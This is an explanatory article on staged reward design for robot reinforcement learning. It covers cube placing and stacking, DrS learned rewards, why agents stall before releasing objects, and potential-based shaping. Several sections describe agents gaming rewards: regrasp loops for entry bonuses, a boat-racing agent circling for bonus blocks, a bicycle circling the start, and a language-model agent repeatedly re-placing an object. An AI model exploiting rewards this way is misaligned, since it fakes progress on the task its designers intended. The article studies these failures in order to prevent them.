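A sum would cause trouble in the third row, because the grasp reward would discourage the gripper from releasing the cube. The code avoids this by overwriting the grasp reward. If the gripper's full opening is 8 cm, it is half open when it holds a 4 cm cube in place, and the reward is 6.75 once the cube is still. Opening further raises the reward towards 7, and letting go of the motionless cube raises it to 8. The gaps between the ranges also leave room for small tuning errors.

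If the stage rewards are constants that rise from one stage to the next, the current-stage reward and the maximum are equal. For example, one of the rewards that Popov and colleagues used for stacking bricks is 1 when the brick is stacked, 0.25 when the gripper holds it but has not stacked it, 0.125 when the gripper has reached it but not grasped it, and 0 otherwise.

### NVIDIA's cube-stacking reward

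NVIDIA's reward for stacking a 5 cm cube on a 7 cm one with a Franka robot arm combines all three rules. The task is part of the collection that NVIDIA released with the simulator described in *Isaac Gym*, and the robot-learning package Rofunc includes the code under NVIDIA's copyright notice.

The code calculates three terms before it checks for success. The distance term approaches 1 as the hand and both fingertips approach the small cube. The lift term is 1 when the small cube's centre is more than 9 cm above the table, whether or not the hand has grasped the cube. The align term approaches 1 as the lifted cube nears its target on top of the large one. The code then replaces the distance term with the align term if the align term is larger.

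If the cube counts as stacked, the agent receives only the stack weight as its reward. Otherwise it receives a weighted sum of the distance, lift and align terms. A cube counts as stacked when its centre is within 2 cm of the target both horizontally and vertically, and the hand is more than 4 cm from the cube. The test doesn't check the cube's speed, so a cube falling through this region can pass.

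Replacing the distance term makes it easier to let go. If the fingertips press on opposite faces of the cube, the distance term is about 0.83. Once the cube is within about 1.7 cm of its target, the align term is higher, and moving the hand away no longer lowers the reward. The lift term also stays active after the release, but only by a small margin, because the centre of a stacked cube is 9.5 cm above the table and the threshold is 9 cm. If the cube stays put, the hand can therefore withdraw without a period of low reward.

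It is less clear what the agent gains by withdrawing. The ordering condition requires the stack weight to at least equal the sum of the other three weights. But the code ends the episode as soon as the cube counts as stacked, so the agent receives the stack weight only once, while it can collect the other terms at every step while it holds the cube. Let w be the sum of those terms per step when all are at their maximum. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 steps left, holding the cube in place gives a discounted return of about 63w. Letting go is the better choice only if the stack weight exceeds that.

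A user's report on NVIDIA's developer forum fits this concern. In the thread *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions*, the user posted training curves from 2022 that peaked at a reward of about 800. The trained policies seemed to stack well, assuming the arm did not need to let go of the cube. This is one person's observation without a measured success rate, and too little training could have had the same effect.

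### DrS: a learned score inside each stage

All the rewards so far need a hand-written measure of progress within each stage, such as a distance or a height. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, replaced these measures with learned ones and kept only the stage tests. The name is short for "dense reward learning from stages", and the reward is a current-stage reward:

R(s′) = k + α · tanh(Dₖ(s′))

Here s′ is the state after the action, k is its stage number, and Dₖ is a small neural network that scores states for stage k. Tanh squeezes the score to between −1 and 1, and α is set to 1/3. In the cube example, a lifted cube would earn between 2.67 and 3.33, a hovering one between 3.67 and 4.33, and a placed one 5. Any α below 1/2 keeps the ranges from overlapping, so the reward satisfies the ordering condition however badly the networks score states.

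To train the networks, Mu and colleagues sort whole episodes by the highest stage that each one reached. For the network of stage k, episodes that got beyond stage k are positive examples, and episodes that got no further than stage k are negative ones. Three episodes of the cube task would be sorted like this:

| Episode | Highest stage | Example for the grasp network (k = 2) | Example for the hover network (k = 4) |
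|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper grasps the cube and drops it | 2 | negative | negative |
| Gripper carries the cube over the bin and keeps it there | 4 | positive | negative |
| Gripper places the cube in the bin | 5 | positive | positive |

Every state in an episode gets the episode's label. One label is weak evidence about any single state, but over many episodes, firm grasps on the middle of the cube appear among the positive examples more often than weak grasps on its edge. The grasp network therefore learns to score firm grasps higher without anyone having defined a good grasp. Training cycles through collecting new episodes, updating the networks and improving the policy.

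The choice of labels matters because the aim is a reward that can train new robots from scratch. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from demonstrations. As the agent improves, the two become indistinguishable and the network's output settles at one half for both, which makes it useless as a reward for the next agent. DrS uses success and failure as labels, which remain distinct however good the agent becomes, and stores old episodes so that it always has examples of both.

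The release problem from the previous section affects some stage tests in DrS. To open a cabinet door, the robot grasps the handle, pulls, then lets go while the door stays still. The code therefore marks the grasp stage as reached whenever the door is open far enough, which amounts to the highest-test rule.

Mu and colleagues tried the method on three families of ManiSkill tasks, with different objects for learning the reward and for testing it:

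| Task family | Stage tests | Objects for learning the reward | New objects for testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | object grasped; object at its goal; robot and object still | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn faucet | handle moving; handle at its target angle | 10 | 50 |
| Open cabinet door | handle grasped; door open enough; door still | 4 | 6 |

The pick-and-place goal is in mid-air, so the robot doesn't have to release the object. Mu and colleagues left out cabinets with a single door, which a robot can open by kicking. They also supplied 100 demonstrations for each of the first two families and 200 for the third, though the method can work without them.

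New policies trained with the learned reward did better in all three task families than policies rewarded only with the stage number k. On pick-and-place and faucets, they did about as well as policies trained with ManiSkill's hand-written rewards. On cabinet doors, policies trained with the hand-written reward did better. Two other methods for learning rewards, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, produced no successes. VICE-RAQ separates successful states from all others, and Mu and colleagues suspect that this gives too little guidance early on, when almost every state is far from success. ORIL learns from a fixed set of data, so the agent can find states that the data doesn't cover and that the reward scores wrongly.

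The bare stage number k performed poorly even though it satisfies the ordering condition. Correct ordering gives better stages higher rewards but doesn't help the agent reach them. The agents in these experiments also used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward ten steps away kept only about 11% of its value. This short horizon makes guidance within each stage very important.

DrS saves a lot of human work on the cabinet-door task. ManiSkill's developers spent over a month on their reward, which has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 constants to tune. The stage tests for DrS take seven lines and one constant, but DrS first needs a round of training to learn the reward.

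### Which parts of DrS matter

Mu and colleagues first varied the design on the pick-and-place tasks by merging stages. With two stages instead of three, the learned reward could still train new policies, but more slowly. Keeping a separate stage for coming to rest worked slightly better than keeping one for the grasp, perhaps because it is hard for a robot to stop abruptly without a reward for doing so. With a single stage, the reward failed to train policies on the new objects, even though the original policy had learned its own tasks about as well as with the full method.

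They then loosened the stage test for whether the object is at its goal from 2.5 cm to 5 and 10 cm, which made little difference to the speed of learning. Success was still defined as 2.5 cm and still earned the highest reward, so the agent had to bring the object that close to earn it. The result suggests that thresholds between stages can be loose, but it doesn't show that the threshold for success can be.

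The experiment closest to the subject of this section replaced the formula with a sum of the scores for all stages:

R(s′) = tanh(D₀(s′)) + tanh(D₁(s′)) + tanh(D₂(s′))

New policies trained with this sum did much worse. One likely reason is that a state in a later stage can now earn less than one in an earlier stage if the networks score it badly, and errors in the two scores for the other stages can outweigh the score for the current stage. Mu and colleagues take the result as evidence for scoring the current stage alone. However, the sum also leaves out the stage number k, so the experiment cannot show how a sum of scores would have performed with k added back.

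Yang and colleagues found a related weakness in their stage-and-progress reward. When they removed the stages and used a single estimate of overall progress, the agent had trouble doing the steps in the right order.

The success-and-failure labels were also necessary. Mu and colleagues combined a GAIL reward with the stage number and tried several weightings. Policies trained with this reward learned the original tasks about as well as those trained with DrS, but the reward could not train new policies on the test objects. Adding a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the surfaces in the scene) to the networks' usual inputs changed little.

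Mu and colleagues also took the policy that DrS produces while learning its reward and trained it further on the new objects, using different rewards. It improved quickly at first with all of them. The learned reward gave the best final result, slightly ahead of the hand-written one, while results with the stage number alone varied widely from run to run. Guidance within the stages therefore helped even a policy that could already do most of the task.

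## Why agents stop at an intermediate stage, and how to prevent it

An agent can learn to stop at an intermediate stage even when the reward rises with each stage. Under the maximum with gates, the cube example gives 0.7 per step for holding the cube over the bin and 1.0 for a placed cube, so it meets the ordering condition. The agent may still keep holding the cube if success ends the episode, if the reward drops between release and landing, or if a failed attempt loses too much reward.

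### When success ends the episode

Suppose the gripper holds the cube over the bin from the first step, with a reward of 0.7 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. Holding the cube forever gives a discounted return of 0.7/(1 − 0.99) = 70, and holding it for 200 steps gives 60.6. If success ends the episode, placing the cube gives a single reward of 1.0. Even waiting until the last moment to let go reduces the total reward, because the cube takes about three steps to fall and the agent gives up about 2.1 in hover reward to gain 1.0.

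Whether 70 or 60.6 is the right figure depends on how the algorithm treats the time limit. Many algorithms estimate the return from a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the reinforcement learning toolkit Gymnasium, explains that the algorithm should add no future value after a true terminal state, but should still add the estimated value of the last state when the time limit ends the episode, because the task could have continued. An agent trained this way estimates the return from hovering at about 70, even though no episode lasts longer than 200 steps.

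### The dip between letting go and landing

Now let the episode continue after success, so that a placed cube earns 1.0 at every step. Because of the gates, the agent earns at most 0.1 per step from the moment the gripper opens until the cube lands. Counting that as zero, and with no time limit, letting go is better than holding on if

γᵈ · (reward per step when placed) > (reward per step when held)

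where d is the length of the dip in steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a dip of three steps, the left side is 0.97, well above 0.7. The dip could last 35 steps before holding on became the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.8, as in the DrS experiments, the left side is only 0.51, and the best policy never opens the gripper.

Even at 0.99, the dip can mislead an agent that is still learning. Before the agent has seen a cube land in the bin, its value estimate for a falling cube comes from earlier drops, which all ended badly. An algorithm that scores actions by the next reward and the estimated value of the next state will give a low score to a chance opening of the gripper over the bin, and so make it rarer. This continues until repeated landings have propagated the landing reward back through the value estimates.

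### When a failed attempt costs too much

Suppose that the cube sometimes hits the rim and bounces away, and that the agent can then earn only 0.1 per step for staying near it. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is better than holding on when

p · 1.0 + (1 − p) · 0.1 > 0.7

Trying to place the cube earns more reward than holding it only if the probability of success, p, is above two thirds. An early policy that succeeds in one attempt out of five receives an average reward of 0.28 per step by trying and 0.7 by continuing to hold the cube. Training then discourages the attempts from which the agent could have learned to place it.

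In general, the success rate must exceed (held − failed)/(placed − failed), where each term is a reward per step. Ignoring the fall, this threshold is the same for any discount factor and any amount of time left, provided that the three rewards stay constant. Changing the rewards or the consequences of failure moves it a long way:

| Situation | Held | Failed | Placed | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
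| Cube example | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 67% |
| A failure ends the episode | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 70% |
| The arm can recover the cube and hover again within 40 steps | 0.7 | 0.5 on average | 1.0 | 40% |
| A placed cube pays twice as much | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 32% |
| A placed cube pays five times as much | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 12% |

The third row shows why learning to pick up a dropped cube also helps with placing it. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If releases over the middle of the bin succeed nine times in ten and releases near the rim almost never do, the agent can learn to release the cube over the middle even while its overall success rate is low.

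In *WoCoCo*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to jump across stepping stones, with one stage per stone. Each stage had a contact goal (which feet should touch the stone) and a task goal (holding a certain arm posture). Without a reward for completed stages, the humanoid learned to leave the contact goal unmet, which kept it out of the next stage while it continued to earn its other rewards.

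Their remedy is a stage-count reward, which at every step gives the robot credit for the number of stages completed so far, provided that it meets the current task goal. With the jumping task's weights, having one foot right and one wrong gives 120 per step in the first stage but −120 in later stages, so moving on lowers the reward. The stage count adds 160 for each completed stage, which raises the −120 to +40 after one stage and +200 after two.

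The condition on the task goal is meant to stop the robot from collecting reward from the stage count while neglecting the task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also warn that if the number of stages is unknown in advance, the designer may have to cap the count to prevent the robot from exploiting it.

An agent may also stop at a stage because it hasn't explored enough to find the next one, rather than because it is avoiding it. This happened to the humanoid when it was trained without a separate bonus for visiting rarely seen states. It held its arm posture and never jumped.

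### Stacking Lego bricks in 2017

Popov and colleagues met several of these problems in their work on stacking one Lego brick on another. The simulated arm had three fingers, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The reward had five possible components:

| Component | When it pays | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
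| Grasp | the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | the bricks are stacked | 1.0 |
| Smooth reach | rises as the fingers approach the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth approach to stacking | rises as the held brick nears its place on the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

They compared four combinations of these components, training ten agents for each. They then repeated the comparison with some episodes starting with the brick already in the gripper:

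| Components used | All episodes start with both bricks on the table | Some start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | no progress | no progress |
| Grasp and stack | learns to grasp, very slowly | some agents solve the whole task |
| Reach, grasp and stack | learns to grasp much sooner, then stops improving | better than before |
| All five | solves the whole task | faster and more reliable |

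The third combination stalled even though the reward for a stacked brick was four times the reward for a held one. By the formula above, if a failed attempt leaves the gripper near the brick with a reward of 0.125, stacking is worth trying once it succeeds in about 14% of attempts. Risk is therefore unlikely to explain the stall. The agent probably stalled because it rarely stacked the bricks by accident, and nothing in the reward guided a held brick towards the other one.

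The smooth approach term supplied that guidance, but it also raised the reward for holding the brick in the right place to 0.5, which increases the success rate needed from 14% to 43%. Guidance towards the end of a stage makes the next stage easier to find, but it also makes stopping just before that stage more rewarding.

While designing the components, Popov and colleagues also had an agent that would not stack, because on releasing the object it would stop receiving the grasp reward before it started receiving the stack reward. In another case, the reach and grasp rewards produced a grip unsuitable for stacking, so the way the agent completed the grasp stage blocked the next one.

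Some stalls came from too few network updates, not from the reward. On the easier task of stacking a brick that starts in the gripper, the original learning algorithm, which updated its networks once per simulated step, made no visible progress in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first agents succeeded after about 200,000 steps.

In the end, the trained policy for the whole task succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

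### Paying after success, or paying it all at once

The simplest way to stop termination from causing a stall is to continue the episode after the task is finished. In the cube example, placing the cube then earns up to 100 in discounted reward, compared with 70 for hovering. The agent also learns to leave the cube alone afterwards. However, this takes more simulation time, since if the cube is placed at step 120, the remaining 40% of the episode is spent simulating a finished task.

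*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives a version of NVIDIA's cube-stacking reward in which the episode ends only when time runs out. Ignoring the dip and risk, the stack weight therefore only has to exceed the reward for one step of holding, whereas in the version that ends at success it has to exceed about 63 times that amount.

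The designer can instead end the episode at success and give a terminal bonus large enough to replace the reward the agent could have collected by continuing. In the cube example, the bonus must exceed 70, or about 72 if the cube takes three steps to fall. A bonus of 1.0/(1 − 0.99) = 100 equals the discounted value of earning 1.0 per step forever. Ending the episode also lets the simulator start a new attempt at once.

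However, the right bonus depends on the discount factor. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the return from endless hovering to 140, so a bonus of 100 is too small. A large bonus also makes errors in the success test more serious. If a cube passes the test for one step and then bounces out of the bin, the agent receives 1.0 when the reward is given at each successful step, but the full 100 under the terminal bonus.

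A more radical option is to pay only for improvement, so that hovering earns nothing. A later section covers it.

### Paying for the release

A designer can fill the dip by rewarding the act of letting go. The cube-stacking code in ManiSkill does this once the held cube is on top of the other one:

reward = 6 + (release + stillness)/2

The release term is the gripper's opening as a fraction of its maximum, and it jumps to 1 as soon as the gripper no longer grasps the cube. The stillness term is 1 for a motionless cube and falls towards 0 as the cube moves or turns faster.

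As the previous section showed, holding the cube motionless with a half-open gripper earns 6.75, and success earns 8. If letting go nudges the cube into sliding at 5 cm a second, the reward is 6.77, so a slightly clumsy release earns no less than holding on. Even if the released cube moves fast, the reward is at least 6.5 as long as the cube stays on top.

The agent still earns at most 2 if the cube falls off, so letting go is worthwhile only if the cube stays on top more than 79% of the time. That is easy when the lower cube already supports it, but the code counts the cube as on top even when the centres of the two 4 cm cubes are up to 3.3 cm apart horizontally. A cube that sits more than 2 cm off-centre, measured along one side, will tip over when the gripper opens. The reward in this stage doesn't depend on the distance from the centre, so it doesn't directly guide the arm to correct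 the position before letting go.

*DASH* (2021), which trains a simulated human hand, adds 5 to the reward at each step when the held object is close enough to its goal, and a further bonus of 20 if the hand releases it there. Whether this favours letting go depends on how often the hand receives the bonus. If it receives the bonus only once, four more steps of holding earn as much.

The reward should also avoid encouraging the robot to let go too soon. *LHM-Humanoid* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated humanoid to carry one object after another through a cluttered room. After each placement, the humanoid has to move clear of the object without disturbing it. The reward for moving away increases with the distance of its hands and torso from the object, up to a cap, but applies only while the object is within a small radius of its goal.

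This reward is zero during the carry, so it doesn't compete with the rewards for carrying. If a careless release knocks the object out of the radius, the reward stops. In the cube example, a designer could likewise reward the distance between the fingertips and the cube once the cube is inside the bin.

### Starting episodes in later stages

An agent that always starts with the cube on the table gets few chances to practise placing it. Episodes that start later in the task provide many more. They also correct the value estimates that cause the dip, because the agent can experience what happens after it releases the cube before it has learned to lift it.

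Starting states can determine whether success-only training works. Popov and colleagues found that it still failed when episodes started with the brick either on the table or in the gripper. It worked when they started episodes at random points along the path of an already trained policy. All ten agents then learned the full task within a million steps, less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. Training from the ordinary start with all five reward components took up to ten million steps. Starting episodes along such a path requires a policy or a person that can already do at least part of the task.

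Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate the starting states without demonstrations. Their method, OmniReset, draws equally from four collections of states:

| Collection | Object | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | anywhere on the table | anywhere in the workspace |
| Near the object | anywhere on the table | close to a possible grasp, open or closed |
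| Grasped | in mid-air | holding the object |
| Near the goal | at or just short of its final position | touching or close to the object, open or closed |

To create the last collection, they place the object at its goal and dislodge it with small random forces. The reward is the same for every task and combines success, the object's distance from the goal and the gripper's distance from the object with penalties for jerky movements and unsafe states. The agent first learned to succeed from states near the goal, then from progressively earlier ones, although nobody had prescribed that order.

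In simulation, the policies succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. Three comparison methods, each given 100 successful demonstrations, learned to finish the harder versions of the tasks from near the goal but struggled when they had to start by reaching for the object.

OmniReset needs many robots simulated in parallel. With fewer, training made progress from near-goal states but not from the beginning of the task. OmniReset also needs a preparatory phase to discard physically impossible states and a program to find varied grasps, which may fail on objects with complicated shapes. The starting states don't determine how the policy solves the task. On the drawer task, the policy flipped the drawer and pushed it in without ever grasping it firmly.

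Late starts alone may not be enough. Chopra and colleagues also used them to train their staged policies, which never completed a placement. An agent that starts with the object in its gripper still has to give up the reward for holding it. Starting some episodes with the object already released at its goal would at least expose the agent to the reward for placing it.

### Raising the rewards of the stage where the robot is stuck

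The designer can also change the rewards during training. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* increases the weight of the stage in which the last episode ended. This works only because each stage's rewards encourage the robot to move on to the next. Once the box is at its goal, for example, the robot receives a reward for lowering it. After that, another reward grows as the policy's probability of closing the gripper falls below one half, so the robot receives some reward for becoming more likely to release the box before it does so.

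The same rule would make stalling worse if it were applied carelessly to the cube example. If the arm got stuck over the bin and the rule doubled the hover reward, holding the cube there would earn 1.4 per step, more than placing it. The rule would have to raise a reward for lowering the cube or opening the gripper instead.

Training records for two robots carrying a box together show how the bottleneck moves. At one point, while they were learning to lift the box, 20 to 40% of episodes ended in each of the first four stages. The robots were still repeating early stages because weak grasps let the box slip, and they learned to try again.

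The hardest step was lowering the box once it had reached its goal, the opposite of what the robots had just learned. With no immediate reward for this step, the policy could collect more reward by staying one stage earlier than by reaching the goal. Between about 2,800 and 3,800 training iterations, the share of episodes ending in that earlier stage grew. The rule raised the rewards for that stage, which pushed the policy forwards again. After learning to lower the box, the policy began to forget how to lift it, and the rule raised the lifting rewards.

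The pair of robots eventually succeeded in 90.3% of simulated trials, slightly less often than the single robot. The method adds only two settings, but the designers still had to write and tune many stage rewards, work they describe as tedious.

Their tests on real robots also included stalls unrelated to the reward. In three trials, two robots delivered the box but stopped before putting it down because the motion-tracking system had lost its signal.

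### Letting the algorithm balance the rewards

The remedies so far change the task, its starting states or the staged reward. HEPO, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead changes the learning algorithm. It uses a task reward r, given only for success, and a heuristic reward h, such as a staged reward, that guides the agent.

HEPO trains two policies side by side. One maximises h alone. The other, which is the one the user keeps, maximises

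(1 + α) · r + h

The weight α starts at zero and never drops below it. It rises while the second policy earns less task reward than the first, and falls while the second earns more. The aim is a policy that does at least as well on the real task as one trained on the heuristic reward alone. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no extra simulation.

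In the cube example, suppose r is 1 at every step when the cube is in the bin. With α = 0, the agent earns 2.0 per step for a placed cube, and the success rate needed to justify an attempt falls from 67% to 32%. With α = 3, the agent earns 5.0 per step and the rate needed is 12%.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, 24 of which involve manipulation. They scored each method on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the expert-written heuristic reward gets about 1, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs:

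| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards added with equal weight | 0.84 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus the discounted change in the heuristic reward | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic reward on a given task. Its advantage was larger when the rewards were worse. Twelve graduate students, working under time pressure, each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. With these rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 and ordinary training scored 0.44. HEPO did better with nine of the twelve, and every method scored zero with the other three. Two of those three had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

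HEPO's usual response to a stall also works only if some episodes succeed. If both policies hold the cube over the bin in every episode, both earn zero task reward, so comparing them does not raise α and the arm can keep hovering. The designer would still need to start some episodes late in the task, or reward letting go, to produce the first placements.

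## Bonuses for entering a stage, and the loops they reward

To prevent stalling, a designer may replace per-step rewards with bonuses for entering each stage. Suppose the agent receives 1 each time the gripper grasps the cube, 1 each time it lifts the cube, and 5 when the cube lands in the bin, which ends the episode. Hovering over the bin now brings no reward, but the agent can collect the grasp bonus repeatedly by opening the gripper and closing it on the same cube.

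Let one round of this take ten steps, or half a second. The gripper closes, opens five steps later, and closes again five steps after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the round forever is worth

1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.46

An agent that does the task properly lifts the cube ten steps after the grasp and places it forty steps after the grasp, which is worth

1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 5 · 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 5.25

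The reward cycle is worth about twice as much as completing the task. Cutting it off after 200 steps only lowers its value to 9.06. The agent is also likely to find the cycle first, because it requires only a grasp, while the bonus for placing requires several more discoveries.

A place bonus above 12.8 would make completing the task worth more than a loop of this speed, but a faster loop would require a larger bonus. If the grasp test uses a single force threshold, the agent can squeeze and relax its fingers on alternate steps and trigger a new grasp every two steps. That loop is worth 50, and the place bonus would have to exceed 72 to beat it. If the test instead requires two consecutive steps on either side of the threshold, the shortest loop takes four steps and is still worth 25.

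If the episode continues after success, a larger place bonus also rewards the agent for repeatedly taking the cube out of the bin and placing it again. This loop is worth 13.3 at one full round every 50 steps, more than the grasping loop, and it would pass an ordinary success test.

### Loops that researchers have observed

The best-known reward cycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that took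 it towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. An entry bonus has the same flaw, since it adds reward when an indicator turns on and subtracts none when it turns off.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going back and forth gains 1 per round. Without discounting, enough rounds add up to more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

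Video games have produced similar loops. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts two cases from earlier experiments with learned rewards. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting reward without making the arrest. In Montezuma's Revenge, it stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key, which is closer to stalling than looping.

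Published cases of a robot arm dropping and regrasping an object to collect a bonus seem to be rare, though developers may notice such loops early and fix them without writing about them. The cube example is a calculation of what the reward favours, and it doesn't show how often a robot would learn the loop in training. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which makes messes to earn more by cleaning them up, is also a thought experiment.

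*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports much the same behaviour in a language-model agent in a text-based household. The agent had to put two spray bottles on a toilet. It placed one, then picked it up and put it back three times before running out of its 50 steps. There is no evidence that a bonus caused this, and the agent may simply have failed to look for the second bottle. Counting how often a trained policy re-enters a stage is a useful first check for a reward cycle, but the rewards have to be counted as well, since a robot may also repeat a stage because the object slipped.

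### Paying for the state removes the gain

When the agent earns reward on every step that a stage holds, it stops earning that reward if it drops the cube. Holding the cube on the table forever is worth 35, at 0.35 per step. Dropping and regrasping it in the ten-step loop is worth 22.8, even if the agent earns 0.1 for staying close while its gripper is open. More generally, no loop can have a higher average reward than its best state, so an agent that can stay in that state gains nothing by leaving and coming back. However, this reward can encourage stalling.

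While the robot holds the right object, OmniGibson's grasp reward function gives it a grasp reward plus a smaller reward for bringing the object close to its torso. Otherwise it receives only a small reward for having its gripper near the object. With the default weights in Stanford's *grasp_task*, holding the object earns between 1.0 and 1.1 per step and being near it earns at most 0.1, before penalties for movement and collisions. Five steps without the object therefore reduce the total reward by at least 4.5, and regrasping only restores the per-step reward for holding it.

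A comment in the code describes a reward that depends on whether the robot was holding the object before and whether it is holding it now. The code stores the earlier grasp state but never uses it to calculate the reward. Another comment lists a penalty for recent drops as a to-do. Even without that penalty, the robot can't gain reward by repeatedly dropping and regrasping the object, because each drop already reduces its reward enough.

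The developers have also disabled the line that would end the episode at the first grasp, noting that this helps prevent resets at different times. The change also avoids a stall in which the robot waits beside the object instead of grasping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting could be worth up to 10, while a grasp that ended the episode would earn about 1.

### A penalty for dropping

A designer who wants to keep entry bonuses can charge for losing the grasp. Suppose a drop costs 1, the same as the grasp earned. If the drop comes five steps after the grasp, one round of the loop is worth

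1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

The two amounts don't cancel because the agent discounts the later one. Repeated every ten steps forever, the loop is worth 0.51.

That remainder is a flaw in the accounting but does little harm here. An agent that grasps the cube once and holds it earns 1, and one that completes the task earns 5.25. A penalty equal to the bonus makes the loop worth less than holding on, whatever the timing. A smaller penalty may not be enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the loop is worth 5.49, which is again more than the reward for completing the task.

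To remove the remainder as well, the penalty would have to be 1.05 for a drop after five steps and 1.65 for a drop after fifty, so no fixed penalty is exactly right for both.

Larger penalties discourage the loop more firmly, but they also discourage attempts to place the cube. Suppose the agent is holding the cube over the bin and has already collected its grasp and lift bonuses. Success earns 5, while a failed attempt incurs the drop penalty and earns nothing further. Ignoring discounting over these few steps, a penalty of 1 makes an attempt worthwhile if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. A penalty of 10 raises that threshold to 67%, so an agent that is still learning to place the cube can stall again, holding it instead of trying. The designer must also make sure that releasing the cube over the bin doesn't count as a drop.

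Heavy penalties suit tasks that end with the object in the hand. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) trains a robot with several finger-like appendages to pick objects up and keep hold of them. The reward includes −10 for a drop and 2 for a stable grasp. An episode also ends early if a held object falls back to the table, so the robot can't regrasp it. The physical robot succeeded in 80% of attempts across 24 objects, but that result comes from the whole system and can't be credited to the penalty alone. Because episodes end at a drop, the agent never practises recovering from one, a skill that would make attempts at placing less risky.

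### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of extra rewards to a common cause and gave a general remedy. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The agent then receives its ordinary task reward plus an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

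F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. The grasp earns 0.99, each further step of holding costs 0.01, and the drop costs 1. The table compares this with the earlier rewards over one round of the loop:

| Reward | Grasp | Each of four more steps of holding | Drop | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
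| Entry bonus and drop penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.049 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the grasp adds 0.990, the four holding charges subtract 0.039 and the drop subtracts 0.951. A fixed drop penalty can't account for the holding charges, because their total grows with the time between grasp and drop. The charge per step is (1 − γ) · Φ, so it disappears without discounting, and the bonus with an equal penalty is then the same as potential-based shaping.

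The cancellation works for any sequence of states. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each positive term reappears as a negative one in the next bracket. This is called a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the loop starts and ends with an empty gripper, both potentials are zero, so the total is zero. If it starts and ends with the cube in the gripper, the total is slightly negative, but the same as for holding the cube still for the same number of steps. Flicker in the grasp test cancels in the same way.

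If the task continues indefinitely and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. Every policy's return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so policies rank the same as they do under the task reward alone.

The slides by Klassen give another proof, which works one step at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

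Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Here R is the task reward and E is the average over possible next states. This equation defines the optimal values in the task with the extra reward, so those values are the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change not of this form, other than rescaling the reward, could make a worse policy optimal, and the designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out. An entry bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, for example if the robot has no way to let go.

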